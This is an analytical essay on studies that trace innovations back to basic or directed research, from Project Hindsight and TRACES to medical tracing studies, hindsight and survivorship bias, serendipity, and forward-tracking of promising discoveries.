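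The same researchers suggested that TRACES might have been right about its own time but wrong about later decades. Science had created many new kinds of machine by the 1950s, and engineers have since spent much of their effort improving them. The researchers guessed that a 2014 study with a 50-year period would reproduce Hindsight's result, at least for systems that depend heavily on engineering. Testing this guess would be expensive, since Hindsight took about 40 person-years, which they valued at about $6 million in 2019.

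They also suspected that TRACES undercounted mission-oriented research and development because it stopped when an innovation was introduced, with much of the engineering still to come. This seems right, and it affects the 70 percent figure more than the choice between 20 years and 50 does.

### Equal weights, and whether the science came first

Kreilkamp, a philosopher who worked at the National Science Foundation, severely criticized Hindsight. His most important objection was that Isenson weighted all events equally. He also thought that historians and scholars of management should have had a larger role in the work. He said little about TRACES, although its headline figure also comes from counting events equally. If the 70% of events classed as nonmission were mostly small contributions to theory, and the other 30% included the decisive steps, that figure would exaggerate the role of nonmission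 research, just as Hindsight's may understate it.

The two studies also used different kinds of records. Isenson's teams relied heavily on engineers' memories, although the 2019 researchers thought the teams' use of archives made this less of a problem. The working papers for TRACES cite published sources. Academic scientists publish most of what they find, while firms often keep engineering work secret or never write it up, so a history based on publications may overstate science's contribution.

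The historian Edwin Layton raised a different objection. The foundation was using TRACES to argue that nonmission research comes first and technology draws on it, but Layton pointed out that mission-oriented work had also prompted later nonmission research. The electron microscope is an example. Knoll and Ruska worked in a high-voltage laboratory where engineers wanted better instruments for recording surges on power lines, and that work led them to study how magnetic fields focus electrons. Biologists then used the microscope to study cells and viruses, with no product in mind. A chart that begins with nonmission research and ends with a product leaves out the nonmission research that practical work prompts.

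The early science can still be important if Layton is right, but his objection undermines the idea that scientists fill a fund of knowledge and engineers only draw on it, because engineers add to it too. If a government cut practical research to pay for more nonmission research, it might also lose some of the questions and instruments that nonmission research depends on.

Hindsight's claim that practical needs guide useful research also had critics. In *The influence of market demand upon innovation* (1979), Mowery and Rosenberg reviewed Hindsight and TRACES along with studies which concluded that market demand was "calling forth" innovations. They objected that many such studies had confused demand with need. People have countless needs that nobody can yet meet, so a need alone cannot explain why an innovation appeared when it did. Navies wanted quiet propellers long before scientists understood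 cavitation, and what engineers could do about the noise depended on what was already known.

In *Technological Innovation*, Kelly, Kranzberg and colleagues (1975) also doubted that necessity is the mother of invention, since so many needs have produced no inventions. They were equally sceptical that innovations derive from scientific discoveries, an idea they noted underlies the argument for government support of basic research. They thought the idea held, if at all, only for fairly modern times, and that even then the relationship was "much too complicated" for simple cause and effect. The foundation had funded their review, as it had TRACES, so the work it funded did not always reach a favourable conclusion.

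### Battelle's follow-up

The foundation followed up with a second study, which the research organisation Battelle completed in 1973. Battelle also traced innovations over a long period, but it covered more of them. It re-examined some of the TRACES cases, including ferrites and the oral contraceptive, and added others, such as the heart pacemaker and hybrid corn.

Its main change was to separate decisive events from other significant ones. Battelle's researchers first listed the significant events in each history, then picked out the smaller number they judged to have given the innovation an essential push. Nonmission research made up a smaller share of the significant events than it had in TRACES, and a smaller share still of the decisive ones. The drop among significant events suggests that the 70 percent figure in TRACES depended heavily on which cases the institute had chosen and how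 its teams had classified them.

The figure for decisive events needs more careful interpretation. Battelle's test avoids the equal weights Kreilkamp complained about, but it favours work done close to the finished product, so necessary research can fail the test just because it came early. A chemist who studied crystals in 1895 could not have given computer memory a push, because there were no computers, even if nobody could have made the memory without what he learned.

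## Later tracing studies in medicine and defence

In 1966, the year Hindsight's first findings came out, President Lyndon Johnson said that scientists had done a great deal of basic research and that it was time to "zero in on the targets". Julius Comroe, a physiologist, and Robert Dripps, an anaesthetist, objected that policy makers were applying a result about military hardware to medicine without checking whether it held there. They ran their own tracing study of heart and lung medicine and published it in *Science* in 1976.

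### Ten advances in heart and lung medicine

*From Bedside to Bench* (Grant, Green and Mason, 2003) reconstructs Comroe and Dripps's method. The two men asked 40 physicians to list the most important advances in their field, then had another 40 to 50 specialists vote on the list. The top ten included open-heart surgery, drugs for high blood pressure, antibiotics and polio prevention. With the help of 144 consultants, Comroe and Dripps identified 137 "essential bodies of knowledge" that medicine had needed before these advances could reach their present state. For open-heart surgery, these ranged from blood typing to wound healing.

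Comroe and Dripps then examined about 4,000 scientific articles and picked out 529 as key. An article qualified if it had an important effect on later research that led to one of the advances, or if it reported data, an idea, a method or a drug that an advance needed. They classed an article as clinically oriented if its authors mentioned, even briefly, an interest in diagnosing, treating, preventing or explaining a disease. By this test, 217 of the 529 (41 percent) were not clinically oriented.

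They also reported that 62 percent of the key work was basic research, but they called research basic whenever the investigator looked for the mechanism behind an effect, whatever the reason. Research with a clinical aim makes up 25 of the 62 points, and the other 37 are closer to what the OECD means by basic research. So most of the key work had a medical purpose when scientists did it, although the share without one was still more than a hundred times the undirected share in Hindsight.

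The share also varied widely between advances. Only 16 percent of the key articles on polio had no clinical aim, compared with 56 percent of those on high blood pressure. If the specialists had not voted for the three advances with the highest shares (high blood pressure, oral diuretics and new diagnostic methods), the overall figure would have been 31 percent instead of 41.

### The attempt to repeat the study

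Smith (1987) called the study unscientific in *Comroe and Dripps revisited*. Comroe and Dripps had not explained how they chose the 40 physicians, how many of those they approached had replied, or how they counted the votes. Grant and colleagues took up Smith's challenge to do better and tried to repeat the method on intensive care for newborn babies.

They completed the first step by surveying doctors, nurses and other staff in three rounds. In the second and third rounds, respondents voted on the answers from the round before. The last questionnaire went to 1,758 people. Mechanical ventilation ranked first. Replacement surfactant, which stops the air sacs in a premature baby's lungs from collapsing, ranked second. Antenatal steroids, which doctors give to women about to deliver early so that the baby's lungs mature faster, ranked third. Steroids may have ranked that high partly because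 an office error put them on the questionnaire twice.

They could not complete the second step because they found no workable rule for what counts as essential knowledge. When they applied Comroe and Dripps's definition strictly, every advance had much the same history, from a discovery through animal trials to human trials, but when they relaxed it, the history expanded to include engineering and statistics. For example, doctors had known about antenatal steroids for years but used them widely only after a researcher pooled the results of earlier trials, so the statistical method for pooling trials was arguably essential too. They also found no systematic, reproducible way to decide which papers were key.

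Comroe and Dripps had collected some evidence on this last point. For 42 of their tables of research, they asked outside reviewers to choose the key articles independently. The reviewers chose an average of 8.4 per table, and Comroe and Dripps chose 6.7. But they did not report how many articles were on both lists, so nobody can tell how far the 41 percent depends on who chose the articles.

Grant and colleagues concluded that the study was not "repeatable, reliable or valid". They made a good case that it was not repeatable, but they did not show that its finding was false, since they never produced a rival list of key articles for heart and lung medicine. Experts may well recognise important work in their own field. But Comroe and Dripps wanted to show the value of basic research, admitted that an analyst's expectations would influence the sorting, and left no way to check how much theirs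 did.

### Following citations instead of experts

Grant and colleagues then used citations instead of experts. For each of five advances (the top three, plus intravenous feeding and ultrasound), they collected papers published between 1995 and 1999. They kept the most-cited 5 percent of the works those papers referenced, then repeated the process with the papers they had kept until they had four generations. The oldest generation was typically about 17 years older than the newest. They classed each paper by its journal, on a standard scale from clinical observation to basic research.

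Between 2 and 23 percent of papers in the oldest generation had appeared in basic journals. Their summary gives the upper figure as 21 percent, but their data for steroids show 23. They thought this undermined the evidence for spending more on basic research, but warned readers not to make too much of the numbers.

The warning was justified. More than a third of the papers were in journals that the scale did not cover, and Grant and colleagues left these in the total, which lowers every percentage. The scale also has a category called clinical investigation, which includes journals such as *Immunology*. Much of the work in such journals looks for mechanisms, so Comroe and Dripps would probably have called it basic. Recalculating the shares for the oldest generation gives the following:

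| Advance | Basic journals, as share of all papers | Basic journals, as share of classified papers | Basic and clinical investigation journals, as share of classified papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical ventilation | 18% | 28% | 53% |
| Replacement surfactant | 21% | 39% | 72% |
| Antenatal steroids | 23% | 37% | 73% |
| Intravenous feeding | 4% | 9% | 48% |
| Ultrasound | 2% | 3% | 11% |

The last column overcounts basic research, since some papers in those journals would fail Comroe and Dripps's test. Still, its figures for surfactant and steroids exceed Comroe and Dripps's 62 percent, so much of the apparent contradiction between the two studies may come from how they defined basic research.

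The dates of the cited papers are a more serious problem. The first human trial of antenatal steroids was reported in 1972, but half the papers in the oldest generation for steroids date from 1980 or later. The first human trial of surfactant was reported in 1980, and half the papers in its oldest generation date from 1983 or later. The citations therefore lead mostly to research that tested and refined existing treatments, so the method, like Hindsight, provides more evidence about how innovations were improved than about how they originated.

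Grant and colleagues separately described the origin of antenatal steroids. In 1969 a researcher named Liggins was studying how hormones trigger labour in sheep when he noticed that lambs born early after the hormone treatment had well-aerated lungs, while many untreated ones died because they could not breathe properly. Grant and colleagues say nobody could have predicted the medical use of this work at the time, and it took about 30 years to become standard practice. One American estimate is that the steroids could save between $16.5 million and $145 million a year in treatment costs. An advance can therefore depend on a basic study even if only a small share of the papers behind it are basic.

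### The science behind important drugs

Drugs are easier to trace than types of care because each has an approval date and usually a known target in the body. *Fundamental science behind today's important medicines* (Spector, Harrison and Fishman, 2018) traced 28 drugs. Other scientists had already named these the most transformative medicines in the United States between 1985 and 2009, so the researchers could not pick examples to suit their argument.

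According to the Harvard Gazette's *For new medicines, turn to pioneers* (2018), researchers asked whether each drug's history began with an observation about the roots of disease, whether the biologist who made the discovery expected it to matter for a medicine, and how long it took anyone to realise that it did. They repeatedly checked their answers with outside experts. They traced about eight in ten of the drugs to one or more fundamental discoveries that offered no clear path to a drug. On average, approval came 30 years after the discovery.

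One example is ACE inhibitors, a family of blood pressure drugs. Scientists discovered renin, a substance from the kidney that affects blood pressure, in 1898. They discovered angiotensin, the hormone that renin helps to produce, in 1939, and by 1956 they understood the enzyme that the drugs block. Few people thought of using these discoveries to treat high blood pressure, because until the 1950s doctors generally believed the condition was harmless.

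The first ACE inhibitor won American approval in 1981. The lag was 83, 42 or 25 years, depending on which discovery is counted as the start. At a discount rate of 7 percent, a dollar spent in 1898 would have to bring in about $275 in 1981 to break even, and a dollar spent in 1956 only about $5.40. Other estimates of the lag for drugs also depend on the starting point. *Timelines of translational science* gives a median of 36 years from the start of research on the underlying technology to the first approved drug, but only eight years from the first clinical trial. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, a review of such estimates, lists a study of drug histories in which the time from the enabling research to the market ranged from 11 to 67 years.

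Spector and colleagues claim that today's most transformative medicines "exist because of" discoveries made without regard to practical outcome. This is plausible for ACE inhibitors, since chemists could hardly have set out to block an enzyme that nobody knew about. But a history of what happened cannot show whether researchers looking for a blood pressure drug in the 1950s would soon have found the enzyme themselves. The sample also leaves out fundamental discoveries that led to no medicine.

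### Starting from grants

Comroe and Dripps, Spector and colleagues, and the Hindsight and TRACES teams all started from successes and traced them back to earlier research. Grant and colleagues suggested starting from old research and tracing what came of it, and health economists at Brunel University were already piloting such a study. RAND Europe, the research institute where Grant then worked, later led a larger study of this kind, Project Retrosight, published in 2011.

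Its researchers took 29 grants for research on heart disease and stroke, awarded in Australia, Canada and Britain around 1990. They drew the grants from separate groups so that the sample would include both basic and clinical research and both high and low impact. They wrote a history of each grant, and a panel scored the grants for academic impact and for wider effects on policy, health and the economy. Clinical grants had greater wider effects than basic ones. Academic impact did not predict wider effects, and a few of the grants accounted for most of the economic benefit. Basic research with a clear clinical motivation tended to do well on both kinds of impact. A later RAND study of mental health research also found that clinical work had done more for patients than basic work.

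This is better evidence for comparing the two kinds of research than any history of a successful drug, because the sample includes grants that achieved little. Its main weakness is that the researchers assessed the grants after only 15 to 20 years, while the drugs that Spector and colleagues studied took 30 years on average. A basic grant from 1990 could still have been on schedule to produce an important medicine when the panel gave it a low score. A sample of only 29 grants could also easily have missed the rare project with enormous benefits, which is what defenders of basic research usually have in mind.

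### Hindsight Revisited

The US Army returned to Hindsight's method in 2004, when its head of science and technology asked for histories of some successful weapons. *Critical Technology Events in the Development of Selected Army Weapons Systems* (Lyons, Chait and Long, 2006) summarised the results for the Abrams tank, the Apache helicopter and the Stinger and Javelin missiles.

They counted "critical technology events", which they defined as ideas, concepts, models and analyses that had a major impact on a weapon's development. This is a broader unit than Hindsight's research event. It includes management decisions, such as giving the Abrams a gas turbine instead of a diesel engine, and even ideas that the Army never used in the finished weapon. From interviews and correspondence, Lyons and colleagues identified 134 events and judged who had done most of the work on each:

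| Who did most of the work | Abrams | Apache | Stinger and Javelin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government laboratories | 30 | 19 | 6 |
| Government laboratories and industry jointly | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Industry | 7 | 13 | 18 |
| Other | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| All events | 55 | 44 | 35 |

"Other" covers universities, foreign governments and management decisions by the US government. The original Hindsight also credited government laboratories and industry with about nine-tenths of the events. Lyons and colleagues agreed with Isenson that research is more likely to be used when researchers work closely with the people who need it, but like him they had studied only successful weapons.

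The table shows who did the work but not why, so it gives no new figure for undirected research. Most events came late in development. Lyons and colleagues warned that this was not evidence against basic research, because they had counted only improvements over each weapon's predecessor. A longer history of the Abrams's infrared sights, for instance, would have included quantum theory and solid-state physics.

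Lyons and colleagues disagreed with one conclusion of the original study, Isenson's view that recent science mostly explained things engineers were already using. They held that basic research directly supplies the foundations of new weapons, usually before development begins. Their count cannot support this because it leaves out most of the research done before development. Their main example is a dart-like tank round that drew on basic research into propellants, composite materials and how projectiles penetrate armour. They described this research as problem-driven, so it is evidence for directed basic research and has little bearing on curiosity-driven research.

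Lyons had directed the Army Research Laboratory and Chait had been chief scientist of the Army Materiel Command, and they recommended strong support for the Army's laboratories. In a sequel, *Some Recent Sensor-Related Army Critical Technology Events* (2013), Ratches, Chait and Lyons credited Army laboratories alone with 24 of 42 events, or 57 percent. But they had chosen all five projects from the Army's own research portfolio, so a high share was to be expected. They also did not yet know how much any of the projects would matter, because the projects were so recent.

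### Agreement and disagreement among the studies

After five decades of such studies, it is hard to deny that research with no use in view has contributed to important innovations, often decades later. TRACES found this for materials and instruments. Comroe and Dripps found it for medicine, as did Spector and colleagues. Even Grant and colleagues, who were sceptical of the case for basic research, gave an example in Liggins's work on sheep. The studies also fairly consistently support the view that improvements to an existing product come mainly from people who know what is wrong with it.

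The size of the contribution is still unknown, because it depends on how credit is assigned. *Public research funding and pharmaceutical prices* describes an analysis of 26 transformative drugs and drug classes. The public sector played some part in virtually all of them. It supported key basic research for 19, helped to discover 11 and could claim sole credit for discovering four. Its share therefore ranges from 15 percent, if only sole discovery counts, to almost 100 percent, if any involvement counts. Tufts CSDD (2025), a centre at Tufts University that studies the drug industry, reports that the private sector carries out 67 to 97 percent of drug development. This is compatible with a large public role, because development is the later work of turning a discovery into a medicine.

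Researchers could measure how consistently people apply a tracing rule, although better records would not settle which rule is right. Two teams could separately trace the same drug under the same written rules and publish how many of their key events matched. Comroe and Dripps came close to doing this with their 42 tables, but did not report how many events matched.

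## Hindsight and survivorship bias in stories of discovery

Most people meet the case for basic research as a story about one discovery, such as Galileo and his telescope. Flexner (1939), in *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge*, recalled asking George Eastman, the founder of Kodak, whom he considered the most useful worker in science. Eastman named Guglielmo Marconi, the radio pioneer. Flexner, who directed the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, replied that Marconi's share was "practically negligible". He gave the credit to Maxwell and Hertz for their work on electromagnetic waves, and said that neither man had given any thought to use. He added that curiosity had driven the people behind most of the great discoveries that benefited mankind. (He also held that research needs no practical justification at all, and evidence about payoffs has no bearing on that.)

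In the United States, the Golden Goose Award has honoured such stories since 2012. According to the Association of American Universities, Representative Jim Cooper conceived it as a response to earlier awards that mocked odd-sounding research. One of the 2015 awards went to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who had shown cats black dots on a screen to study how the brain handles vision. Fienberg (2015) writes that their research began to progress quickly when somebody pushed a glass slide too far on a projector. The research later helped doctors treat childhood cataracts.

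To win a Golden Goose Award, research "must already have led to" significant social or economic benefits, and preference goes to results that nobody foresaw. The winners are a good answer to mockery, because a few examples are enough to show that research with a silly title can be useful. But research that produced no such benefits isn't eligible, and in practice research that worked out just as its sponsors had planned isn't either. The list therefore can't show how often odd-sounding research proves useful, or how often useful results come as a surprise.

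### Penicillin and vulcanised rubber

BBVA OpenMind's *Fleming and the Difficult Beginnings of Penicillin* calls penicillin the most cited example of an accidental discovery. In the popular version, Alexander Fleming went on holiday in 1928 and left a dish of bacteria in his London laboratory. A mould spore drifted in through an open window, and when he came back, the bacteria near the mould were dying.

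Parts of the story of Fleming's discovery of penicillin are doubtful. Asimov Press's *The Penicillin Myth* points out that Fleming's staff rarely if ever opened the laboratory window, because they wanted to keep contaminants out. Ronald Hare, who had worked in the same department, later grew bacteria in the ordinary way and then added Fleming's mould. The New York Review of Books reports that the mould had no effect, so something about Fleming's dish must have been unusual. Robert Root-Bernstein has suggested that Fleming was deliberately looking for antibacterial substances when he found the mould. Fleming's notebooks might settle the matter, but *The Penicillin Myth* was written without access to them and relies on Hare's and Root-Bernstein's books.

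The mould on Fleming's dish may have been an accident, but he had already spent years studying substances that kill bacteria. *Howard Florey, Alexander Fleming and the Fairy Tale of Penicillin* describes how he searched for them in human secretions and found one, the enzyme lysozyme, after he sneezed on an earlier dish. Yaqub's *Serendipity* (2018), a study of accidental discoveries, says instead that a drop fell from his runny nose.

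Fleming did not turn penicillin into a drug. Howard Florey, Ernst Chain and Norman Heatley did much of that work at Oxford, and a US government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, helped to produce it in quantity. According to Linda Hall Library's *Alexander Fleming*, the press gave Fleming all the credit, and he himself spoke of "the Fleming myth" for that reason. The later work also has a story of luck. Yaqub writes that Mary Hunt, a laboratory aide, "happened to notice" a mould on a rotten cantaloupe that produced far more penicillin than Fleming's strain. But according to the American College of Physicians' *The Mold in Dr. Florey's Coat, by Eric Lax*, a review of a history of penicillin, her laboratory had sent her to the markets to look for moulds, so she was lucky to find such a good one but found it through a deliberate search.

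The development of penicillin was only partly directed. Florey said in a 1967 interview that he and his colleagues had started because it was an interesting scientific exercise, without thinking of suffering humanity. The history also includes a probable accident, a researcher with a practical interest, and a wartime production effort, so it supports no simple conclusion about which kind of research to fund.

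A storyteller can also choose where to begin, and that choice decides whether need or curiosity seems to come first, even if every event in the story is real. We can call this narrative selection. Yaqub follows penicillin back through a chain of eight lucky events to a Peruvian fever remedy. In the 1850s William Perkin was looking for a way to make quinine, the malaria drug, when he stumbled on a dye made from coal tar. Paul Ehrlich later found that dyes could stain bacteria selectively, which led him to think that chemicals might kill them selectively too. A history that begins with Perkin therefore starts from a practical search for a medicine. Flexner's history of bacteriology starts instead with Ehrlich as a student, filling his desk with coloured spots in what Flexner called "apparently aimless fooling".

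It is also uncertain whether each step in these stories helped bring about the next. Yaqub considers Ehrlich's idea vital to the search for antibiotics, but *The Fairy Tale of Penicillin* suggests that Ehrlich's work also discouraged that search. His syphilis treatment contained arsenic and was dangerous, and it convinced doctors that such chemicals were too toxic to use inside the body.

Charles Goodyear's discovery of vulcanised rubber is a simpler example of how the choice of starting date changes a story. Natural rubber softens in heat, and Goodyear found a way to prevent this when he accidentally let a mixture of rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove. If the story starts on that day, the discovery looks like pure luck. But Yaqub notes that Goodyear had been working on the problem for ten years, and including that decade makes it a story of unusually stubborn directed research. A tracing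 study can limit this choice by fixing the starting date in advance, as Project Hindsight did, although its cutoff left out most of the older science.

### How knowing the outcome changes judgement

Anyone who writes the history of a discovery knows how it ended. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) reports experiments, first published in 1975, on how this kind of knowledge affects people's judgement. Fischhoff gave students in Israel short descriptions of events they were unlikely to know about, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each description came with four possible outcomes. One group estimated the probability of each outcome without knowing what had happened. Four other groups read the same text with a final sentence saying which outcome had occurred, but the sentence named a different outcome for each group, so at most one group was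 told the truth.

Students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a probability of 34 percent on average. Those who read that the British had won gave it 57 percent, although they were supposed to judge only from the description. A Gurkha victory got 21 percent from students who did not know the outcome and 38 percent from those who read that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events and several groups of students. In all 24, students who read that an outcome had happened gave it a higher probability than students who did not know the outcome, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

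He then asked other students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points more likely than students who did not know it. When he asked another group to guess what uninformed people had answered, the gap was 8.7 points. So people are mostly unaware of this bias, and telling them to ignore what they know does little to remove it.

Later research suggests that the effect is real but often small. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of only 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it more likely. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's register of repeated experiments, lists three attempts to replicate Fischhoff's work. One with 890 participants succeeded in 2021, and two later ones failed.

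Hindsight bias can make basic research look more promising than it was. In Fischhoff's experiments, learning an outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it, and the effect was larger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely. If the same doubling applied to research that had a 1% chance of leading to a product, people looking back on its success would put that chance at about 2%. They might then expect too much from similar research today.

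The bias can also make practical work look too easy. Flexner told Eastman that "Marconi was inevitable". He may have been right, since other people were experimenting with wireless signals in the 1890s. But by 1939 most American homes had a radio, which made it hard to imagine how the work might have failed. Fischhoff compares this to solving a maze backwards, since someone who starts from the exit does not see all the wrong turnings. Hindsight bias does not consistently favour either side, because critics of basic research can make the same mistake in reverse. Once everyone knows what Hertz's waves are good for, it seems that a sensible planner could have ordered the research, even if nobody at the time could have said what to order.

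Fischhoff also found that students' beliefs about the outcome affected which facts they considered relevant, which is more worrying for tracing studies. He asked them to rate how much each fact in the description had mattered, on a scale from one to seven. One fact was that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed that the British had won gave it 5.8, and those who believed that the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.1. TRACES required a similar judgment, because it picked out the key events behind an innovation already known to have succeeded. Comroe and Dripps made the same kind of judgment when they chose key articles in medicine. Both groups of researchers had months to check documents, which may have protected them better than a student with a half-hour questionnaire. But they probably still gave too much weight to research that fits neatly into the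 path to the finished product, and too little to work that seemed equally important at the time.

### From the share of successes to the chance of success

A tracing study that avoided hindsight and chose a fair starting point would still have survivorship bias, the error of judging an activity only by its successes. Isenson admitted that Project Hindsight had this limitation. Tracing studies estimate what share of successes came from basic research, but a funder needs to know how likely a piece of basic research is to succeed.

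The two can be connected if we know how much effort went into each kind of research. Let *s* be the share of key events that came from basic research, and *e* the share of all research effort, successful or not, that was basic. If there were K key events and the total effort was E, basic research produced sK events from eE of effort. Other research produced (1 − s)K events from (1 − e)E. Dividing the first yield by the second cancels K and E, and leaves

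relative yield = [s / (1 − s)] ÷ [e / (1 − e)]

The relative yield is the odds that a key event came from basic research, divided by the odds that a unit of effort went to basic research. A value of 1 means that the two kinds of research produced key events at the same rate per unit of effort.

Take the 70 percent share that TRACES reported, and imagine that it came from ten key events among 1,000 projects of equal size. Seven of the ten were basic, but the number of basic projects is unknown:

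| Basic projects out of 1,000 | Basic projects that led to a key event | Other projects that led to a key event | Relative yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 7 of 300 (2.3%) | 3 of 700 (0.4%) | 5.4 |
| 700 | 7 of 700 (1%) | 3 of 300 (1%) | 1 |
| 900 | 7 of 900 (0.8%) | 3 of 100 (3%) | 0.26 |

The same finding is therefore compatible with basic research being more than five times as productive as other research, equally productive, or about a quarter as productive. TRACES cannot show which is true, because its teams did not count the research that led nowhere.

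The missing figure has to cover the same kinds of work and the same period as the key events, so the 1968 federal budget does not work for TRACES. Hindsight comes closer to meeting this condition. Science accounted for 9 percent of its events and about a quarter of the budget, which gives a relative yield of about 0.3. This is probably too low because so much of the spending was recent.

For medicine, it would be fairly easy to estimate how much of all research had no clinical aim. Comroe and Dripps found that 41 percent of their key articles had none. A researcher could take a random sample of all articles on the heart and lungs from the same years and classify them by the same rule. If 20 percent of the sample had no clinical aim, such articles would have been about 2.8 times as likely as the others to become key. If the share were 60 percent, they would have been less than half as likely.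 Articles are only a rough measure of effort, since some cost far more than others and failed projects often produce none. But even a rough estimate would make the 41 percent easier to interpret.

### Accidents in directed research

Defenders of basic research often treat an accidental discovery as an argument for research without a goal. The assumption is that a planner can't order a discovery that nobody expects, so scientists should be free to follow their curiosity. Yaqub tested this assumption by sorting accidental discoveries according to how the search began and what the discovery solved. He spent six months in the archive of Robert Merton, the sociologist who brought the word "serendipity" into social science, and gathered 118 examples there. He ended up with four types, named after Merton, Horace Walpole (who coined the word in 1754), Vannevar Bush and the economist Paula Stephan:

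| Type | How the search began | What the discovery solved | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mertonian | With a defined problem | The same problem, by an unexpected route | Goodyear's vulcanised rubber |
| Walpolian | With a defined problem | A different problem | Viagra, which Pfizer was developing for angina |
| Bushian | With no particular problem | A problem that already existed | Saccharin, which Constantin Fahlberg discovered when he noticed a sweet taste on his hands |
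| Stephanian | With no particular problem | A problem that arose later | Hans Christian Ørsted's discovery that an electric current moves a compass needle, later used in the telegraph |

Half of the types begin with what Yaqub calls targeted research, so an accidental discovery is not by itself evidence that undirected research works better. Several of Flexner's examples fit this pattern. He described how workers in Count Chardonnet's rayon factory found a better way of spinning the fibre when the water supply failed. He also noted that mathematicians developed the theory of probability to make sense of gambling, but it became the basis of insurance.

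The causes of accidental discoveries, too, can arise in directed research, including in industrial laboratories. Yaqub identifies four and thinks that most cases need more than one. Sometimes an observation stands out because a theory predicted something else. Sometimes one person has the habits or instruments to notice what others miss, like the pathologist Robin Warren, who kept seeing bacteria in stomach samples when specialists believed there were none. Many discoveries follow a spill, a contaminated dish or some other mistake. Others depend on contacts, as when Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson asked physicists to explain a faint noise in their antenna and learned that it was radiation left over from the early universe. If Yaqub is right, a funder who wants more lucky discoveries should tolerate some untidiness and support a variety of methods, whether or not the research has a practical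 goal.

Yaqub's types are harder to apply than they look in the table. Fahlberg's research on sugar was broad and had no specific goal, but a sugar importer was paying for it, so it could count as targeted. Yaqub initially classes the discovery of Teflon as Stephanian, although the chemist who made it was looking for a refrigerant and so had a defined problem.

A research problem can also be well defined without being practical. Hubel and Wiesel had a definite question about how the brain responds to images, and their accident with the slide helped them answer it, so their discovery counts as Mertonian even though they were doing basic research. Some of the accidents that Yaqub counts as targeted may therefore have come from curiosity-driven research.

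His collection also cannot show which type is most common. He required only that each example be plausible, and Merton had left himself many notes to check stories that he never managed to confirm. Anyone using serendipity to argue for undirected research would have to show that such research produces more accidental discoveries than directed research for the same effort, or more valuable ones. The relative-yield formula applies to the first claim if accidental discoveries are counted instead of key events.

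### When a few successes pay for everything

The claim about value is the best reply to everything above. If a handful of discoveries are worth more than all the rest together, the success rate of research hardly matters. Flexner conceded that the waste in curiosity-driven research "looks prodigious", but said that all the waste in developing bacteriology was "as nothing" compared to the benefits. Yaqub also thinks the size of lucky discoveries may matter more than their number, and cites the chain that led from quinine to penicillin.

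Suppose a government funds 1,000 undirected projects and 1,000 directed ones, at $1 million each. Of the directed projects, 300 succeed and bring in $5 million each, or $1.5 billion. Only one undirected project succeeds, but it brings in $5 billion. Undirected research then returns $5 for every dollar spent, compared with $1.50 for directed research, even though it produces 1/300 as many successes. In that case, the famous stories would not be a misleading sample, because the projects behind them account for almost all of the return.

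This is only a possibility, however, and Flexner gave no figures to show that it is true. He also picked bacteriology after it had succeeded. A fair account of the waste would include the fields that never produced a Pasteur, as well as the failed experiments in bacteriology. Directed research has also had enormous successes. Vulcanised rubber came from one man's long search for it, and penicillin would have remained a curiosity without the production effort. Returns can be highly skewed in both kinds of research, and if they are, the skew is no reason to prefer either.

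The example also depends heavily on how rare the great successes are. If one undirected project in 5,000 made $5 billion, instead of one in 1,000, undirected research would return only $1 for every dollar spent, less than directed research does. These two cases would be very hard to tell apart. A study of 1,000 undirected projects would find no great success 37 percent of the time if the true rate were one in 1,000, and 82 percent of the time if it were one in 5,000, so finding none would be weak evidence against undirected research. Its defenders could keep predicting another great discovery for decades without anyone being able to disprove the claim, but they would have little evidence for it.

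Better evidence would start with a complete list of the projects funded in some field and period, with the cost and purpose of each recorded before anyone knew the results. Grant proposals are an imperfect record of purpose because, as Yaqub warns, applicants write what they think will win the money. Someone would then have to follow all the projects for at least 30 years, including the ones that produced nothing, and estimate what each was worth. They would also have to set the rules for sharing credit in advance. Otherwise they could credit the full value of penicillin to each of the eight lucky events behind it, and so count the drug eight times.

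With such data, an analyst could compare the total returns on directed and undirected research, with and without the two or three largest successes. If undirected research had the higher return only when those successes were included, the argument from skewed returns would be correct for that field. A funder would still want to know whether successes of that size had occurred at a similar rate in other fields and decades, since one discovery like penicillin is little evidence of when to expect another.

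## Following research forward from grants and promising discoveries

To measure how often research succeeds, investigators can choose a set of projects before anyone knows the results, then track what became of each one. This avoids survivorship bias because it counts the failures too. Project Retrosight did this with 29 grants, and other studies have done it with 101 promising discoveries and with hundreds of thousands of grants. The success rate they find still depends on how long they wait and what they count as a success.

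### Promising discoveries after two decades

Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis (2003), in *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, started from articles that appeared between 1979 and 1983 in six major basic science journals, including *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*. They kept the 101 articles that clearly claimed a new way to treat or prevent disease. They then looked for randomized trials, in which chance decides which patients get the treatment, and for use in medical practice. By October 2002, about 20 years later, the promises had got this far:

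| Stage reached | Articles out of 101 |
|---|---|
| At least one published randomized trial | 27 |
| At least one trial with a favourable result | 19 |
| Licensed for clinical use | 5 |
| In wide use | 1 |

One success in 101 is too few to estimate the true rate precisely. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 19.

Twenty years was probably long enough to see whether most of the promising technologies would be tried on people, even though the drugs that Spector and colleagues traced took 30 years on average. A technology with no published human study after 10 to 12 years was unlikely to get one later, so most of those that nobody had tried on people by 2002 probably never would be, at least in the form the original article proposed.

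A technology that never reached a randomized trial has not necessarily failed. Of the 27 that did reach one, 19 had at least one favourable result, although journals are more likely to publish favourable results. The choice of what to test may also be poor. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis, 2006) describes a review of 1,026 experimental stroke treatments, in which those that went on to human trials had worked about as well in animals as those that did not. The low success rate therefore reflects decisions by companies and doctors as well as the quality of the discoveries.

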